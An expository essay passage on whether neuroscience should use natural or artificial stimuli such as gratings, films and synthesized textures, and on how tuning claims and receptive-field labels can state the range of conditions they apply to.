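A photograph on a laboratory screen is natural in only some respects. An animal normally moves its eyes several times a second, and each movement changes the image on the retina. Experimenters usually prevent these movements by paralysing the animal or training it to stare at a point. The introduction to *Latency shortening with enhanced sparseness and responsiveness in V1* notes that V1 neurons respond differently to an image when an eye movement brings it into view than when it flashes up.

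*Detailed characterization of neural selectivity in free viewing primates* describes a method that, unlike most experiments, lets animals look wherever they like. Researchers then use the animals' eye positions to reconstruct what fell on each receptive field. This requires very accurate eye tracking, because errors in gaze position blur the estimated receptive field. Although the animals view the screen naturally, the patterns on it can be artificial.

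Colour and habitat also matter. An ordinary camera records red, green and blue for display to people, which differs from what an animal's eye would detect. *Natural Images from the Birthplace of the Human Eye* describes a collection of photographs from the Okavango Delta in Botswana, a savanna much like the one where human eyes probably evolved, including some taken while following a troop of baboons. Its makers also converted the images into estimates of how many photons each type of human cone would absorb per second. The converted images represent human visual input better than most photographs do, but they don't do the same for a mouse's visual input.

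*Challenging Paradigms Through Ecological Neuroscience* goes further, arguing that natural perception involves several senses in an awake animal that moves with a purpose. A mouse, for instance, finds its way more with its whiskers than by sight. The article acknowledges that an experiment with all these features would be extremely hard to analyse, so experimenters have to decide which ones matter for their question.

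Experimenters can't solve the problem by showing every possible image. The number of possible colour images on an 800 by 600 screen is about 3.5 million digits long, though nearly all of them look like noise and no animal will ever see them. A person who makes three eye movements a second for 16 hours a day takes in about 5 billion views in 80 years. An experimenter who shows four images a second gets through 14,400 in an hour, so even a perfectly natural sample would cover only a tiny fraction of those views.

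Natural images also vary more in ways the experimenter isn't studying. *Linking normative models of natural tasks to descriptive models of neural response* points out that natural scenes moving at the same speed differ much more from each other than the usual moving gratings or dots do. A neuron's average response to each speed may look the same for natural and artificial stimuli, but the average predicts its response to any one natural scene much less accurately.

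### What a tuning claim asserts

Some of the dispute comes from what people mean when they say that a cell "prefers vertical".

| Meaning | What would show that it is false |
|---|---|
| In this experiment, the vertical grating evoked the most spikes | An error in the recording or analysis |
| For gratings within a stated range of contrast, size and stripe width, vertical will evoke the most spikes | Another orientation evoking more within that range |
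| The cell prefers vertical because its inputs have receptive fields in a vertical row | Inputs with a different arrangement |

A model based on the cell's orientation tuning might predict its responses to a film badly even if all three statements are true. The film may contain contrasts outside the stated range, or the cell may have inputs besides those in the row. The poor predictions would refute the broader claim that the cell's orientation preference is enough to predict its responses in general.

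Carandini and colleagues want a model to do more than predict a neuron's responses, but they don't require it to explain how the neuron's biology produces them. They think researchers can use a good model to answer the question "What does this neuron compute?" without describing the cell's wiring.

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward argues that a generalisation explains an outcome if it correctly describes how the outcome would change under some interventions, even if it doesn't hold under all of them. An intervention is a deliberate change to one factor. For example, a spring's force is proportional to how far someone stretches it, but only until the spring permanently deforms. The rule still explains why a spring pulls harder when stretched 2 centimetres than when stretched 1.

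By this standard, an orientation tuning curve can explain why a cell fired less when the experimenter turned a grating by 20°, even if the curve is useless for films. Some explanations hold over a wider range of conditions than others. The rescaled tuning curve of the fly neuron H1 explains more than the original because it holds for several spreads of speed.

Woodward's account also supports part of Rust and Movshon's objection. A model fitted to films might rely on a feature that merely accompanies the real cause. It would predict new films well but fail when an experimenter changed that feature alone, which artificial stimuli make possible. But a defence of gratings based on this account needs a known range, and a film changes so many properties at once that it can be hard to say whether it falls inside that range.

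### Extrapolating from the laboratory

Other sciences have the same difficulty. Philosophers call one version of it the extrapolator's circle. To know that an experimental result will hold in another setting, researchers need to know that the two settings work the same way. But if they already knew how the second setting works, they wouldn't need the experiment.

Daniel Steel's *Across the Boundaries* (2008) argues that researchers can extrapolate from one setting to another without already understanding the second in full, by comparing only the steps where the two are likely to differ. For example, aflatoxin, a poison made by mould, causes liver cancer in rats but hardly affects mice. To judge whether people respond more like rats or mice, toxicologists could compare how the three species break the poison down.

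The same approach works for a neuron. An experimenter who suspects that gratings and films differ mainly in what surrounds the receptive field can keep the centre of a film unchanged and alter only the area around it, as Haslinger and colleagues did. If the responses hardly change, the surroundings aren't why a grating-based model fails on that film. This method depends on guessing where the differences lie, so it can miss one that nobody has thought of. *Vision toolkit part 1*, a review of eye-tracking research, notes that much of what researchers believe about eye movements in complex tasks is still extrapolated from simple laboratory tasks.

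### Naturalistic stimuli under experimental control

In 2016, the Vision Sciences Society held a symposium on the dispute, *Artifice versus realism as an experimental methodology*. Movshon again defended synthetic stimuli, asking, "What more could a reasonable person want?" But the stimuli he listed included textures with controlled statistics, which are much closer to natural images than gratings are.

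Ziemba, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Contextual modulation of sensitivity to naturalistic image structure in macaque V2*, explain how to make naturalistic textures. A computer passes a photograph of a material such as bark or pebbles through filters that resemble V1 cells. It measures how strongly the outputs of different filters vary together across positions, orientations and sizes, then adjusts white noise to match these statistics. The result looks much like the original material, and starting from different noise gives a new sample. For comparison, the researchers scramble the phases of each texture, which preserves its power spectrum but removes the other statistics.

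V1 neurons respond about equally to the textures and the scrambled versions on average, but neurons in V2, the next visual area, respond more to the textures. Ziemba and colleagues measured the difference with a modulation index:

$$M = \frac{r_{\text{texture}} - r_{\text{noise}}}{r_{\text{texture}} + r_{\text{noise}}}$$

Across 42 V2 neurons in anaesthetised macaques, the average index was 0.08 for patches the size of the receptive field and 0.18 for the largest patches. A neuron with an index of 0.18 fires about 44% more for the texture. Earlier experiments with gratings had found little difference in selectivity between the two areas. Photographs might have revealed a difference, but the researchers couldn't have said which statistics were responsible for it.

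The method can detect sensitivity only to the statistics its designers include. These are based on a model of V1 and averaged over the whole image, so the method can't test how neurons respond to a single object. The link to perception is also uncertain. In *Neuronal and Behavioral Responses to Naturalistic Texture Images in Macaque Monkeys*, Ziemba, Goris and colleagues (2024) confirmed the difference between V1 and V2 in two awake monkeys. But single neurons were much worse than the monkeys at telling textures from noise, and their firing predicted only one monkey's choices.

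Similar compromises exist for other questions. At the 2016 symposium, David Brainard recommended realistic computer graphics for studying colour, because an experimenter can change the lamp or the object's surface and have the program compute the image. Jenny Read described experiments on praying mantises, which strike only at targets that look enough like prey. Within that limit, she wanted to use images that never occur in nature, such as those with opposite contrast in the two eyes, to test how mantises judge distance. In hearing, *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* reports that receptive fields measured with synthesized animal calls predicted responses as well as those measured with real calls.

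Another approach starts with a natural scene and changes it slightly. A talk abstract listed by World Wide (2025) describes experiments that did this in the retina and revealed nonlinear computations in ganglion cells. For a smooth response and a small change $\boldsymbol\delta$ to an image $\mathbf{x}$,

$$r(\mathbf{x}+\boldsymbol\delta) \approx r(\mathbf{x}) + \nabla r(\mathbf{x})\cdot\boldsymbol\delta$$

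If the changes are random and independent, an experimenter can estimate the gradient without interference from correlations in the scene. The gradient acts as a receptive field for that one scene. For the toy unit that squares its input, the gradient is $2x$, so the experimenter would find a slope of 2 at $x = 1$ and −2 at $x = -1$. The unit's apparent preference therefore depends on where the measurement starts. Every scene needs its own set of measurements, though, and the result holds only for images close to that scene.

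### Labels that state their range

Researchers can also state the conditions under which a unit's description applies. They could expand "prefers vertical" to "prefers vertical among gratings of 1 to 4 cycles per degree at 50% contrast, in anaesthetised cats; not tested on films". They could label neuron 221 in BERT "most active for questions about song meanings on Quora". These labels are clumsy, but other researchers can tell which new inputs would test them.

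Stating a range for each property isn't always enough, because the properties may occur in different combinations. In the two-sound auditory example, each frequency band took the same values equally often in both sounds, but a model fitted to responses to one sound predicted responses to the other badly. So the label also has to identify the stimulus ensemble.

Researchers may also protect a label by narrowing the range of stimuli it covers each time it fails. A label that began as "bug detector" could become "bug detector for dark bugs", then "bug detector for dark bugs moving jerkily", without ever being counted as wrong. To avoid this, researchers would have to state the range before the test and count any failure inside it against the label.
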